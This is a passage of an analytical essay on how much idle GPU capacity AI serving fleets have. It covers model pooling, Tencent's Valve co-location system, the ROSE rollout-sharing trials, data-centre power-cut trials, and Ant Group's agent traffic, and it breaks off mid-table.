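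The number of copies depended on tokens more than on requests. Over two months, requests to one popular DeepSeek model stayed roughly level, but the tokens it processed and the number of copies both declined. With fewer copies, the load on them became less even. On overloaded copies, time to first token for the slowest 10% of requests rose sharply, especially for long prompts. Small pools need proportionally more headroom than large ones, and uneven load increases that need.

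The trace shows how unevenly a large catalogue of models is used. It can't be used to calculate how much of Chutes' fleet was idle, because it records requests and response times but not how busy the GPUs were.

### Why models need fewer GPUs together

Suppose model A is a coding assistant and model B is a chatbot that people use mostly after work. Each needs the following number of GPUs, including headroom:

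| | Model A | Model B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day (9 hours) | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Evening (6 hours) | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Night (9 hours) | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| GPUs to own | 40 | 40 | 55 |

With separate fleets, the operator needs 80 GPUs, which are in use 46% of the time on average. With a shared fleet it needs 55, and average use rises to 67%. Moving GPUs from model A to model B in the early evening is easy even if loading a model takes ten minutes. If both models peaked during the day, the shared fleet would also need about 80 GPUs, saving only a little on headroom for random bursts.

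Pooling also leaves the operator with fewer GPUs to lend out. At night, 70 of the 80 GPUs in the separate fleets are free, compared with 45 of the 55 in the shared one. Adding the saving from pooling to the idle capacity of the separate fleets would count 25 GPUs twice.

*AlpaServe* (2023) had already found that pooled models need fewer copies to handle peaks in demand. It split each model over several GPUs, so that a burst of requests for one model could use hardware that the others were not using. Its evidence on when requests arrive was indirect, because no open trace of requests to AI models existed and its tests replayed logs of ordinary cloud functions instead.

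*C2CServe* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that peaks don't coincide. In a three-week Alibaba trace of 89 models, the median active model was idle in 96% of hours. Bursts were not perfectly aligned, so one model was often busy while another was idle, and total demand was smoother than demand for any single model.

How much this saves depends on what "not perfectly aligned" means. Suppose 100 models each need one GPU in 4% of hours. If their busy hours are independent, nine GPUs are enough 99% of the time. If all the activity falls within the same eight hours of the day, each model is busy in 12% of those hours, and the operator needs 20 GPUs to have enough in 99% of them. Both numbers are far below 100, so pooling GPUs for models used this rarely saves a lot even when their schedules are fairly similar.

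Luo and colleagues treat the 89 models as language models, but this may be wrong. The study they cite for the trace is about diffusion models, which generate images, and *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) also links that study to a dataset of image-model requests. The trace still supports the general point about rarely used models, but the 96% figure may not hold for chatbots.

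### Forecasting the peaks

An operator that shares GPUs between models has to know which model will need them next. Lou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WarmServe*, predict the largest number of simultaneous requests that a model will receive in the next five minutes. They start from the average for the same five minutes on the previous seven days, then add a correction based on how far demand has departed from that pattern in the last ten windows. If the usual peak between 9:00 and 9:05 is 100 requests and demand this morning has been running 8 above normal, the forecast is 108. (The correction is supposed to give recent windows the most weight, although the published formula has the weights in reverse order.)

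On a trace from Microsoft's Azure, these forecasts were 92.7% accurate on average, with an average error of 7.3%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an operator would need about 19% more capacity than forecast to meet demand in 98% of the windows, so it couldn't run its GPUs 92.7% full. The forecasts are also made only five minutes ahead, using demand from the minutes just before, so the result is little evidence of how well an operator could decide at 8pm how many GPUs to lend until morning.

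WarmServe prepares for bursts of requests by loading the weights of several models onto one spare GPU, which can then serve any of them. Five minutes is enough time to prepare. When one model gets a burst, WarmServe gives it the whole GPU and removes the others. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the first token arrived after 0.32 seconds, compared with 25.3 seconds when the weights were in the server's ordinary memory and the serving software had to start. For a 70-billion-parameter model, which needs four GPUs, the times were 0.67 and 40.3 seconds. One spare GPU can therefore replace several separate reserves, as long as the models that share it don't have bursts at the same time.

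### Companies with a few heavily used models

A company that sells a handful of popular models has little to gain from switching between them every few seconds. By the formula above, a model that receives one request per second and takes 17 seconds to answer each one is almost always active, and a frontier model receives far more requests than that. Its idle capacity consists of room in its batches and copies of the model that aren't needed at quiet times. Aegaeon's 82% is not evidence about either.

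Demand for popular models also comes in bursts. On Model Studio, requests to one 270-billion-parameter model with more than 2,000 GPUs sometimes exceeded its reserved capacity. A shared reserve helps when the other models have few requests, but a few models that serve the same office-hours customers will often be busy at the same time.

These companies do have some rarely used models, such as older versions that a few customers still depend on. Lou and colleagues note that OpenAI offers more than 20 model variants through its API. Suppose a company keeps 20 old models, with two copies of each in three regions and eight GPUs per copy. Those models would occupy 960 GPUs (20 × 2 × 3 × 8), no matter how few requests they received. That is about 1% of a 100,000-GPU fleet, so even perfect pooling would free very little of it. It would be 43% of a fleet the size of DeepSeek's in February 2025, which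 peaked at 2,224 GPUs.

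## Tencent and two trials: diverting capacity while customers are served

Most of the evidence so far concerns GPUs that operators found idle or moved to other work. It gives little indication of what customers experience when the GPUs serving them also run other work. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, has run other work alongside customer requests on about 8,050 GPUs. Researchers have also tried this with reinforcement-learning work on up to 64 serving GPUs. A separate series of trials reduced the power use of running clusters to see which jobs slowed down.

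Tencent's *Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to keep two models on the same GPU. The online model handles requests that need a quick answer. The offline model does work such as document processing and runs only when the online model has no request in progress.

### Pausing offline work in under a millisecond

When a request arrives, the offline model has to free the GPU quickly. Some earlier systems waited for the current kernel to finish, but serving software often bundles all the kernels of one decode step into a single unit, so the GPU has to complete the entire step, which can take tens of milliseconds. Other systems stop between the model's layers, and the wait can be hundreds of milliseconds if the offline model is reading a 32,000-token prompt.

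Valve interrupts GPU work partway through instead of waiting for a break. Programs send work to a GPU through channels, and the driver can switch a channel off. The GPU then saves the half-finished work in a buffer and can later continue from the same point. On a server with eight GPUs, the interruption initially took more than 5 milliseconds because the driver handled the GPUs one at a time. Changing one line of the driver cut this to less than 1 millisecond.

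The procedure for each request is as follows:

1. Valve monitors the commands that the online model sends to the GPU. At the first one, it switches off the channels of all the offline work on that server.
2. The online model generates its answer. The GPU is briefly idle between decode steps, but Valve keeps the offline work paused.
3. Valve switches the channels back on once the online model has been idle for twice the longest gap it has measured between decode steps.

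If the longest gap between decode steps is 5 milliseconds, Valve waits for 10 milliseconds of idle time before it starts the offline model. The offline model then gets 90 milliseconds of a 100-millisecond idle period and none of an 8-millisecond one. Because no gap within an answer should reach 10 milliseconds, the offline model can't restart until the answer is complete, so each request waits for it to pause at most once. A rival method, GPreempt, runs offline work in the gaps between decode steps. This could add hundreds of small delays to a 500-token answer, which slow the answer and lengthen the queue behind it.

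To keep this guarantee, Valve can use a GPU only when the GPU has no online work. A GPU counts as busy even with one request in a batch that could hold 100. If requests arrive independently and an average of a are in progress, the GPU is empty for e^(−a) of the time, the same formula as for the rare models on Alibaba Cloud's marketplace. That is 37% of the time for an average of one request, 14% for two and less than 1% for five. Valve therefore gets almost no capacity from a well-filled GPU unless the operator first moves that GPU's customers to another copy of the model.

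### Taking back the memory

The online and offline models keep their KV caches in one pool of GPU memory, and Valve reserves part of it as headroom for the online model. When the online model has used 90% of this headroom, Valve multiplies the headroom by a fixed factor. When demand is low, Valve releases it one block at a time. Growing the headroom quickly and shrinking it slowly makes sense because too little delays customers, while too much only slows the offline work. If the online model still runs short more often than the operator allows, Valve releases blocks less frequently.

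When a large burst exceeds the headroom, Valve has to take memory that the offline model is using. It pauses the offline model, redirects the addresses of the chosen blocks to a dummy page, and gives the real memory to the online model. The dummy page keeps the offline program from crashing when it resumes and tries to read memory it has lost, but the program then reads meaningless data and may produce some wrong tokens. Valve therefore reports the lost blocks to the serving software, which discards the affected requests' intermediate results and recomputes them from the prompt and the tokens already generated. This took fewer than 20 lines of changes to the serving software.

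One block often holds parts of several offline requests, so Valve takes the block that would add the fewest tokens to recompute. If a request's cache lies in two blocks, taking the second adds no recomputation for that request once the first is gone. In a test with two 7-billion-parameter models, this method reduced the loss of offline throughput by 23% to 40% compared with taking the oldest blocks first.

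### Idle for 35% of the time, worth 27% of the fleet

Tencent had used Valve in production for more than three months when Liu and colleagues reported the results. They give the number of GPUs as 8,054 in some places and 8,045 in another, probably because someone swapped two digits. Over one week, offline work ran 34.6% of the time on average. It produced as much as 2,170 GPUs dedicated to it would have, which is 27% of the fleet.

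At full speed, 34.6% of the time on 8,054 GPUs would have been worth 2,787 GPUs. The offline models therefore ran at about 78% of the speed they would have reached with GPUs to themselves. Valve's scheduler estimates the loss for each job before it places it:

share of normal throughput = P(compute) × P(memory) × P(multi)

P(compute) is the fraction of time the GPU is free. P(memory) accounts for the smaller batches that fit in the leftover memory and for work repeated when Valve takes back some of that memory. P(multi) applies to models that run on several GPUs, and falls when those GPUs aren't free at the same time. A job on GPUs that are free 40% of the time, with a P(memory) of 0.8 and a P(multi) of 0.95, would get about 30% of its normal throughput.

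Applying the 27% directly to a popular chatbot would be a mistake, because these GPUs don't run full batches around the clock. By the formula above, a GPU that is empty 34.6% of the time has an average of about one request in progress, though the average could be higher if requests arrive in bursts. Tencent also counts some internal work as online, including reward models, which score another model's answers during training. These models receive large batches at intervals and are idle in between. The published average doesn't separate them from services with outside customers.

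In another respect, the figure may be too low, because it counts only the time when offline work ran. It leaves out the waiting periods after each answer and any GPUs for which the scheduler had no suitable job.

### The cost in latency

Liu and colleagues measured the effect on customers by replaying ten pairs of online and offline production workloads on a test cluster. In all ten pairs, time to first token (TTFT) rose by less than 5% and time per output token (TPOT) by less than 2% compared with running the online workload alone. If the first token normally takes a second, the added delay is less than 50 milliseconds.

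They published no such comparison for the live fleet, and they don't say whether the increases are averages or apply to the slowest requests. Ten pairs are also a small sample. If a quarter of all Tencent's pairs slowed customers by more than 5%, a random ten would still show no such case about 6% of the time. Tencent kept adding GPUs to the system over the three months, which is indirect evidence that its service teams had no serious complaints.

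The replays are good evidence that memory needs as much care as processing time. When the researchers kept Valve's fast pause but never took memory back from the offline model, TTFT rose significantly in four of the ten workloads, because the online model had to use smaller batches and requests queued. They also tried limiting offline work to the smallest amount of memory that had been free at any point in the past hour. Online requests were barely affected, but in four workloads with bursty memory use, offline output was 9% to 100% lower than when memory was never reclaimed.

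The server's CPU is also shared, and a pause on the GPU doesn't protect it. *Measurement-Driven Diagnosis and Mitigation of Host-CPU Co-location Interference in Single-GPU LLM Serving* (2026) tested eight kinds of CPU work alongside a language model. In the worst case, an unprotected web server cut the model's throughput by 78.8%, even though it didn't use the GPU. An operator that lends GPUs therefore also has to reserve CPU cores for its customers.

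### Large models need several GPUs to be free at once

A model too big for one GPU runs on several that work in lockstep, so it can advance only when all of them are free. In Tencent's data, 32% of online instances had GPUs whose busy periods only partly overlapped.

Valve scores each pair of GPUs by dividing the time both are busy by the time at least one is busy. Suppose two GPUs are each busy for 30 minutes of an hour, and 20 of those minutes overlap. At least one is busy for 40 minutes, so the score is 20 / 40 = 0.5. A single-GPU job could use the 30 idle minutes on either GPU, but a job that needs both could use only the 20 minutes when both are idle. Valve accepts a multi-GPU job only if every pair scores at least 0.95.

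The larger an offline model is, the harder it is to find enough GPUs that are idle at the same time. GPUs that jointly serve one online model tend to be busy together, which is presumably why 68% of instances don't have this problem. But an offline model that needs more GPUs than one online instance occupies has to wait until separate instances are idle together. If eight GPUs are each free half the time, independently of one another, all eight are free only 0.4% of the time. Gaps between requests therefore suit offline models that fit on one GPU or within one instance. To run a model as large as DeepSeek's, whose decode units have 144 GPUs, the operator would have to clear whole servers of customer requests.

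### Reinforcement learning on serving GPUs

Gao and colleagues' system, ROSE, uses borrowed GPUs to generate trial answers for reinforcement learning, called rollouts, while customers' requests are still in progress. Rollouts took up more than 70% of the training time in their measurements. They suit borrowed GPUs because a delay of a few seconds hardly matters. Most finish early, and the training step has to wait for a few very long ones anyway.

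The case for borrowing starts from the replay on eight H800s described earlier, where memory utilization was 14.3%. That figure probably measures something other than the share of memory in use, perhaps memory bandwidth. Unless the weights were compressed, the model's 8 billion parameters alone would take up 16 GB at two bytes each, or 20% of an H800's 80 GB. Production figures for memory in use are higher. *Harvest* (Gopal and Kaffes, 2026) cites an average of 43% for an inference-only cluster at a large cloud provider and 42% for a deployment at ByteDance.

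Gao and colleagues ran two versions of the trial:

| | Smaller trial | Larger trial |
|---|---|---|
| Model that served requests | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Model in training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
| Dedicated GPUs for training and rollouts | 16 | 48 |
| Serving GPUs available to borrow | 16 | 64 |

The requests came from a replay of Microsoft's trace, so no real customers were involved. ROSE keeps both models in GPU memory and decides before every step whether a rollout can go ahead. On a decode GPU, it calculates the slack of each request in progress:

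slack = (time of last token + TPOT target) − current time − duration of the next decode step

Suppose the target is 150 milliseconds per token, a customer's last token appeared 20 milliseconds ago, and the next decode step takes 40. The slack is 150 − 20 − 40 = 90 milliseconds. ROSE can therefore run a 60-millisecond rollout step first. The customer then waits 120 milliseconds between tokens instead of 60, which is still within the target. For prefill, ROSE does the same calculation with the request's arrival time and the TTFT target. It always uses the smallest slack among the requests, and it splits rollout prompts into pieces of 512 tokens so that no single step takes long.

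ROSE similarly reserves a portion of memory for serving, for example 20%. If customers' requests start to use up this reserve, ROSE immediately halves the rollouts' memory budget, stops the affected rollouts and sends them to other GPUs. It doesn't raise the budget again until the next training step, so that repeated bursts of requests can't keep switching the same memory between serving and rollouts.

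### Why autoscaling and simple sharing missed the targets

Gao and colleagues compared ROSE with two more obvious methods. Autoscaling removes the serving model from some GPUs when traffic is light, lends them to rollouts and reloads the model when traffic returns. Simple sharing keeps both models on the GPU and schedules rollouts as ordinary requests with a target four times as long. For these they used two existing systems, ServerlessLLM and Prism. The table gives latencies in milliseconds for the slowest 1% of requests:

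| | 7B: TTFT | 7B: TPOT | 32B: TTFT | 32B: TPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 500 | 150 | 1,000 | 450 |
| Autoscaling without rollouts | 315 | 118 | 716 | 313 |
| Autoscaling with rollouts | 1,166 | 136 | 2,426 | 565 |
| Simple sharing | 973 | 115 | 1,625 | 352 |
| ROSE | 338 | 136 | 838 | 398 |

Autoscaling failed because reloading a model takes tens of seconds and bursts arrive within a second or two. Repeated reloading also made the rollouts 21% to 31% slower than under ROSE. Simple sharing kept TPOT within the limit but missed the TTFT target by a wide margin in both trials, because it did not hold rollouts back when a customer's prompt was about to miss that target.

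ROSE needed both of its mechanisms to bring the 7B model's TPOT below the target of 150 milliseconds. When the researchers divided the memory equally between the two models and let both run freely, TPOT reached 1,488 milliseconds. Taking memory back from rollouts during bursts reduced it to 163 milliseconds, and adding the slack calculation brought it below the target.

The team that invented one of the systems also configured its rivals, which is a usual weakness of such comparisons, and the test covers only ten training steps at one point in each model's training. But Liu and colleagues also had trouble with Prism's way of sharing memory when they combined it with their own fast pause, so two separate teams found that method unsafe for customers.

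Customers can get slower service even when there are "no violations". Compared with the serving model running without rollouts, TPOT for the slowest 1% rose by 16% for the smaller model and 27% for the larger one, and TTFT rose by 7% and 17%. The baseline ran on different serving software, so part of the difference may have other causes. Valve's own tests showed much smaller increases, as expected, since it runs offline work only when no customer is waiting. ROSE deliberately uses the margin between the normal response time and the target, and in both trials it used about 60% of the TPOT margin.

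ROSE can therefore lend more capacity when latency targets are looser. A limit of 150 milliseconds per token lets the slowest requests run at just under 7 tokens a second, and a limit of 450 milliseconds lets them run at about 2. An operator with a 100-millisecond target would have missed it in the smaller trial even without any rollouts, and would have needed more GPUs per customer before it could lend any capacity.

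### Doubling the traffic

The researchers then raised the request rate to see when lending would begin to hurt:

| Requests | 7B: TTFT | 7B: TPOT | 32B: TTFT | 32B: TPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rate | 338 | 136 | 838 | 398 |
| 1.5 times | 380 | 149 | 870 | 421 |
| Twice | 459 | 150.1 | 899 | 441 |

At twice the original rate, the smaller model's TPOT was 0.1 milliseconds over its 150-millisecond target, so the GPUs were close to the most customer traffic they could handle while also running rollouts. At the original rate, then, they were serving less than half the customer traffic they could have. As in the eight-GPU replay, the researchers chose the load, so the trial shows only that ROSE can protect customers on a lightly loaded fleet.

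Rollouts took 15% longer at double traffic in the smaller trial and 3% longer in the larger one. Dedicated GPUs probably helped keep the slowdown small, since they did part of the work throughout and ROSE could shift rollouts to them when the serving GPUs were busy.

Another test gives a better idea of what a borrowed GPU is worth. The researchers started with eight dedicated rollout GPUs and made serving GPUs available in addition. If rollout speed is proportional to capacity, the results convert into dedicated GPUs like this:

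| Serving GPUs added | Speed of rollouts | Equivalent in dedicated GPUs | Value of each serving GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.26 times | 2.1 | 52% |
| 8 | 1.45 times | 3.6 | 45% |
| 16 | 1.69 times | 5.5 | 35% |

The decline doesn't necessarily mean that the later GPUs had less spare capacity. A few very long rollouts determine when a step ends, and adding hardware does little to shorten them. ROSE does borrow the GPUs with the lowest recent memory use first, though. Even so, 35% to 52% is plausible next to Tencent's 27%, since ROSE can also work during customers' requests and its GPUs had light traffic.

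Sharing at this level requires enough GPU memory for a second set of weights. In both trials, the rollout model took up about 16 GB on each GPU while it was active. That was a fifth of the memory, and customers' KV caches could otherwise have used it. The trials paired models of similar and fairly modest size. A GPU that a large model nearly fills has no space for a second one. *ModelLess* (2026) describes a system that instead lends whole copies of a model and takes them back within seconds.

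Distance was a smaller obstacle. The borrowed GPUs need the new weights after each training step, and serving GPUs are often in a different data centre. But over 95% of the weights were identical from one step to the next, so ROSE sends only the changes. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this cut the transfer time from 96 seconds to 21 seconds on a fast link (200 gigabits a second), and from 584 seconds to 89 seconds on a slow one (1 gigabit a second).

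### Cutting power by a quarter in Phoenix

Electricity companies sometimes ask large customers to use less power for a few hours. A data centre that complies loses some computing capacity at short notice, much as a serving fleet does when it lends GPUs. Trials of these reductions therefore show which work an operator would give up first.

Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025), in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, ran a trial on 256 A100 GPUs in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. On two days in May 2025, they reduced the cluster's power by 25% for three hours while local electricity demand peaked. They also reenacted a Californian grid emergency from 2020, with a cut of 15% followed by another 10%. Altogether they ran 33 experiments of three to six hours, with 212 jobs.

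Every job had a label showing how much of its average throughput it could lose: nothing (Flex 0), 10% (Flex 1), 25% (Flex 2) or 50% (Flex 3). The control software, Emerald Conductor, could lower a GPU's power limit, pause a job or give it fewer GPUs. It met the power target each time, and no job lost more throughput than its label allowed.

Real-time inference was Flex 0, so training, fine-tuning and batch inference absorbed the cut. The trial used four mixes of jobs, each on 32 nodes of eight GPUs. Multiplying each job's nodes by its permitted loss gives the most throughput that the labels allowed the cluster to lose:

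| Mix of jobs | Flex 0 nodes | Largest permitted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% training, 20% inference | 6 | 36% |
| 50% training, 50% inference, all inference protected | 14 | 25% |
| 50% training, 50% inference, all inference flexible | 0 | 35% |
| 90% training, 10% inference | 4 | 38% |

Training here includes fine-tuning. Assuming all the nodes normally drew the same amount of power, the 18 unprotected nodes in the second mix had to cut theirs by 44%. With a few more protected nodes, the cluster would have had difficulty meeting the target. A fleet that only serves customers would have had no flexible jobs to slow down.

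A 25% power cut doesn't correspond to 25% of the GPUs, either. Lowering a GPU's power limit usually reduces throughput by a smaller percentage than power, at least at first. Pausing jobs loses more throughput for the same power savings, because idle hardware still draws electricity. At the idle and peak power in the earlier energy estimate, an operator would have to pause a third of the nodes to save a quarter of the power. A GPU slowed to save electricity also isn't available to anyone else.

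The researchers selected representative workloads for the jobs and measured each job's behaviour in advance. Most of the researchers also have a commercial interest in the result, because they work for Emerald AI, which sells the control software. The company has since raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.05 billion (Dina, 2026, *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down*).

### Later trials in London, Virginia and Illinois

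The same company led a follow-up trial in London, which ServerNews' *National Grid и Emerald AI успешно умерили энергетические аппетиты британского ИИ ЦОД* dates to December 2025. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, report that a cluster of 96 NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs cut its power use by 10% to 40% for two to ten hours. In one unannounced emergency, it shed about 30% of its load within 40 seconds, though TD World's *UK Trial Demonstrates Data Centers Can Adjust Electricity Demand Using AI Technology* (2026) gives 30 seconds. The software didn't know in advance when jobs would start or finish, so the test was more realistic than the one in Phoenix.

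High-priority jobs kept nearly all their throughput, while low-priority ones slowed down or waited. But all the jobs were training, fine-tuning or batch inference, so none of them involved a person waiting for an answer. The trial therefore shows how quickly an operator can stop work that tolerates delay, but not how much capacity it can spare while serving customers.

Williams and colleagues tested interactive inference separately, using two Oracle clusters of 80 H100s each in Ashburn, Virginia, and Chicago, Illinois. Each GPU ran its own copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. During a winter demand peak in Virginia, they reduced power in Ashburn over 15 minutes to a limit of 375 watts per GPU and held that limit for three hours, while a load balancer sent about 10% of the Ashburn traffic to Chicago.

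In Ashburn, average TTFT rose by about 30 milliseconds. In Chicago, it jumped briefly when the extra requests arrived and recovered once the cluster had started more GPUs. Wilkins and colleagues reported that prefill draws much more power than decode, so a power limit would be expected to raise TTFT. If the GPUs were the 700-watt version of the H100, the limit was 54% of rated power, well below what prefill normally uses.

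Although the researchers describe the traffic as live, a benchmarking tool generated it at a constant rate. They report the average delay, but most latency targets apply to the slowest 1% or 2% of requests, which could have been delayed much longer. *Creating Power Flexibility in Datacenters via Query Routing* continues this research for real-time inference but predicts the savings from estimates of each model's power use.

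The Ashburn test also moved the demand for GPUs instead of reducing it. Chicago's power use rose by 3.1 kW as its GPUs took over the work, which they could do only because some were free. An operator whose regions are all busy at the same hours, as Microsoft's three US regions are, would have less room for such a transfer at the daily peak.

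## Ant Group: an agent platform at night

Most of the spare night-time capacity described so far exists because people send fewer requests at night. Agents could weaken that pattern because software can start their tasks at any hour. An agent works through a task by calling a model repeatedly and running tools between calls.

Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay, runs a platform for agents that do programming, data analysis and office work. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses two weeks of its traffic. The platform runs more than 1,000 copies of open models, such as GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on over 10,000 GPUs. The sample covers 11.69 million requests from 1.42 million tasks.

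### Requests fell far more than GPU activity

| | Weekday daytime | Weekday night | Night relative to day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| GPU utilization | 74.8% | 61.4% | 82% |
| GPU power | not given | 80.0% | at least 80% |

The paper's chart shows power relative to its two-week peak, but it's unclear from the text whether the 80.0% is also relative to that peak or to daytime power. Daytime power can't exceed the peak, so night-time power was at least 80% of the daytime level either way. Energy per request was therefore at least 4.5 times as high at night as by day, and GPU activity per request was about 4.7 times as high.

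Zheng and colleagues do not define "utilization" or "night". Ant's figure is probably the share of time that the chips are active, which is what "utilization" usually means. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that the exact definition varies between chip makers. A counter of instruction throughput could also reach 75%, but only with fairly large batches or a lot of prefill.

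The requests are also only a sample, while the GPU figures cover the whole cluster. The sample averages fewer than 10 requests per second. The median task with a single request took 4 seconds, but even if every request took 30 seconds, an average of fewer than 300 would be in progress at a time on more than 1,000 copies of models, far too few to keep the GPUs active three quarters of the time. Most of the work on these GPUs must be outside the sample, and the 17.6% describes the fleet only if the sample is equally representative at every hour.

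### Automated tasks and heavier requests

Zheng and colleagues don't test any explanation for the gap between requests and GPU activity, but they show that 35.8% of tasks start automatically and are spread more evenly over the day than tasks people start. This helps explain why requests don't fall below 17.6%. It can't explain why GPU activity stays so much higher, because the 17.6% already includes the automated requests.

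Heavier requests could close the gap only if the average request at night needed 4.7 times as much GPU time as one by day. But the median request in an automated task has 27,400 input tokens and 136 output tokens, compared with 52,000 and 206 for tasks that people start, so a larger share of automated tasks at night should make the average request lighter. In the GitHub Copilot data from June 2026, Liu and colleagues found that total tokens and model calls rose and fell almost in step, which also makes a large change in tokens per call unlikely.

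A different mix of models at night could still change the GPU load. Kimi K2.7 Code and GLM 5.1 each received about 9% of Ant's requests, but GLM 5.1 typically occupied 13 times as many GPUs. Expired caches could also add to the load. The median request has 70,026 input tokens and the median cached share is 98.1%, so a typical request leaves only about 1,300 tokens to process. If its cache has expired, all 70,026 must be processed. Zheng and colleagues don't give the model mix or the cached share by hour, so neither effect can be measured.

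### Smaller batches

A GPU can serve far fewer requests without becoming less active. Suppose that reading a model's weights takes 20 milliseconds per decode step, and that each request in the batch adds 0.1 milliseconds for its KV cache:

| Requests in the batch | Time per step | Tokens per second | Share of time active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 26.4 ms | 2,424 | 100% |
| 32 | 23.2 ms | 1,379 | 100% |
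| 11 | 21.1 ms | 521 | 100% |

Halving the batch from 64 to 32 cuts throughput by 43%, but the GPU is still active all the time. An instruction counter might not fall much either, because padding can replace the missing requests, as in Siavashi and colleagues' decode readings.

This effect is large enough to account for Ant's readings. Suppose a fleet has 100 GPUs, each running one copy of a model. By day, 58 of them serve popular models and have 50 requests in progress each, while the other 42 hold rarely used models and average half a request each. If requests arrive independently, the formula applied earlier to Tencent's GPUs gives the share of time that each GPU is active. By day, the 58 are always active and the 42 are active 39% of the time, so the fleet averages 74.5%. At night, requests fall to 17.6% of the daytime level. The 58 still have about nine requests each and are always active,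 while the 42 are active 8% of the time, so the fleet averages 61.5%.

The close match with Ant's 74.8% and 61.4% is weak evidence that smaller batches caused the gap, because a suitable split between popular and rare models would reproduce many pairs of readings. It does show that smaller batches could explain the gap without heavier requests or other work.

### Other work on the cluster

Work outside the agent platform could also explain the gap. If utilization were proportional to load, and agent traffic fell at night to 17.6% of its daytime level, that traffic would account for about 16 of the 74.8 percentage points of utilization by day and about 3 of the 61.4 at night. Work that runs at a constant rate would account for the other 58.5 points in both periods.

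Zheng and colleagues describe the cluster as infrastructure for the agent platform and mention no training or batch jobs on it. They don't rule such jobs out, though, and DeepSeek runs research work on its serving GPUs at night. Since the sample is much too small to keep the cluster busy, it's also possible that some of the remaining traffic is automated and follows a flatter cycle than the sample.

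The two explanations have very different consequences for lending. In the example with smaller batches, the 58 GPUs have 510 requests in progress at night, which 11 GPUs could handle at daytime batch sizes. The operator could lend the other 47, minus whatever headroom it keeps for bursts, even though they all show 100% utilization. Nearly all the idle time the counter records is on the 42 GPUs with rare models, which the operator can't lend unless those models can share hardware or load quickly.

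If other work fills the GPUs, little more than the 38.6% of inactive time is available, and some of that is headroom. The operator could free more only by stopping the other work, which may be as valuable as its replacement.

Based on request counts, Ant's spare capacity at night would be 82% of its daytime use. That is probably too high, because some models have to stay loaded and other work may be running. Based on utilization, it would be 39% of the fleet, which could be much too low if batches shrink at night. Comparing hourly throughput with the attainable maximum would show the actual spare capacity, but Zheng and colleagues count tokens by session, not by hour.

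### Power draw as a gauge of use

Power draw can show that a job has stalled even when GPU utilization is at 100%. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026), a field report on training, describes a deadlock in which most GPUs showed 100% utilization while the job made no progress. Those GPUs drew 190 to 195 watts each, compared with about 135 when idle and 940 to 1,040 during heavy arithmetic.

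Power draw is a weaker guide to spare capacity when a GPU is serving requests normally but could take more. Wilkins and colleagues found that power rises with the number of requests in progress until it reaches a saturation point, which depends on the hardware. Past that point, power can't be used to tell how busy the GPU is. *GPU-to-Grid* (2026) also reports that larger batches draw more power on H100s. The increase is probably much less than proportional to batch size, since the GPU reads the same weights however large the batch is.

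Ant's power figure is consistent with this. Suppose an idle GPU draws 14% of full power, roughly as on the B300, and an active one draws 50%, in the middle of the range for decode. The fall in utilization from 74.8% to 61.4% would reduce power to 88% of its daytime level. If the true figure was 80%, the active GPUs drew about 11% less at night than by day. Smaller batches would produce a drop of that size, but so would a shift from prefill-heavy traffic to other work.

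To estimate spare capacity from power use, an operator would need to measure how power varies with batch size for each model and chip. An outsider who knows only a data centre's electricity use could easily mistake a fleet with nearly empty batches for a full one.

### Waiting agents take up memory

An agent's context can stay in GPU memory while the agent runs a tool or waits for a person. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, measured this for Microsoft 365's Deep Research, an agent that answers questions through long chains of searches and model calls. They estimate that keeping the context of every live session would take 501.8 TB at the peak, or the memory of about 6,300 H100s. Models would be running for only 5.6% of the time that these contexts were in memory. (Microsoft's models are confidential, so the estimate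 uses the cache format of Llama-2-70B.)

The operator can reclaim most of this memory by dropping every context after an hour without a call. This would reduce the total to 140.8 TB and raise the share of calls that have to recompute their context only from 4.07% to 4.53%. A longer pause at night therefore doesn't have to keep GPUs occupied.

Moving active sessions onto fewer GPUs takes extra compute because less of their context comes from the cache. When an agent's next call to the same model stayed on the same deployment (a separate serving endpoint), an average of 89% of its context came from the cache. When the call went to another deployment in the same region, the average was 29%. An operator that closes copies of a model in the evening can therefore expect a burst of extra prefill. This extra work is small if the lull lasts all night, but it makes frequent moves during the day less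 attractive.

### Agents and the daily cycle

Agents already make most of the model calls in some services, including Copilot, where the agent initiated 87% of the calls in Liu and colleagues' data. Copilot's volume still fell sharply at night. A person's prompt sets off each chain of calls, and the median chain finishes in about a minute and nine out of ten within 6.5 minutes, so the load follows people's working hours.

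Deep Research shows the same pattern. Over eight days in June 2026, the application itself issued 89% of its 17 million calls, but the busiest hour still had about 176,000 calls, twice the hourly average. *SMetric* (2026), which studies clusters for a commercial coding agent on Alibaba's Bailian platform, reports peak hours of 10:00 to 12:00. At Chutes, Nixon and colleagues found that calls that return the whole answer at once became more common. Such calls are more likely to come from software than from someone reading along, but the daily cycle persisted there too.

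The share of calls that agents make is therefore a poor guide to how flat demand will be. Whether a person or a program starts the task matters more, and the share started by programs varies a lot between services. In *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of sessions with GitHub's cloud agent, 1.9% of sessions began with a failed workflow, 0.3% with a security, quality or coverage alert, and 0.1% with a rare trigger such as a schedule. Another 10.8% came through the API, Copilot chat or outside integrations, and some of these were probably automatic. Even if all of them were, the automated share would be 13%, far below the 35.8% of tasks at Ant.

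A simple model shows how much automation it takes to flatten demand. Suppose people start tasks evenly over a 12-hour day and none at night, while automated tasks arrive at the same rate around the clock:

| Automated share of requests | Night relative to day | Peak-to-average ratio |
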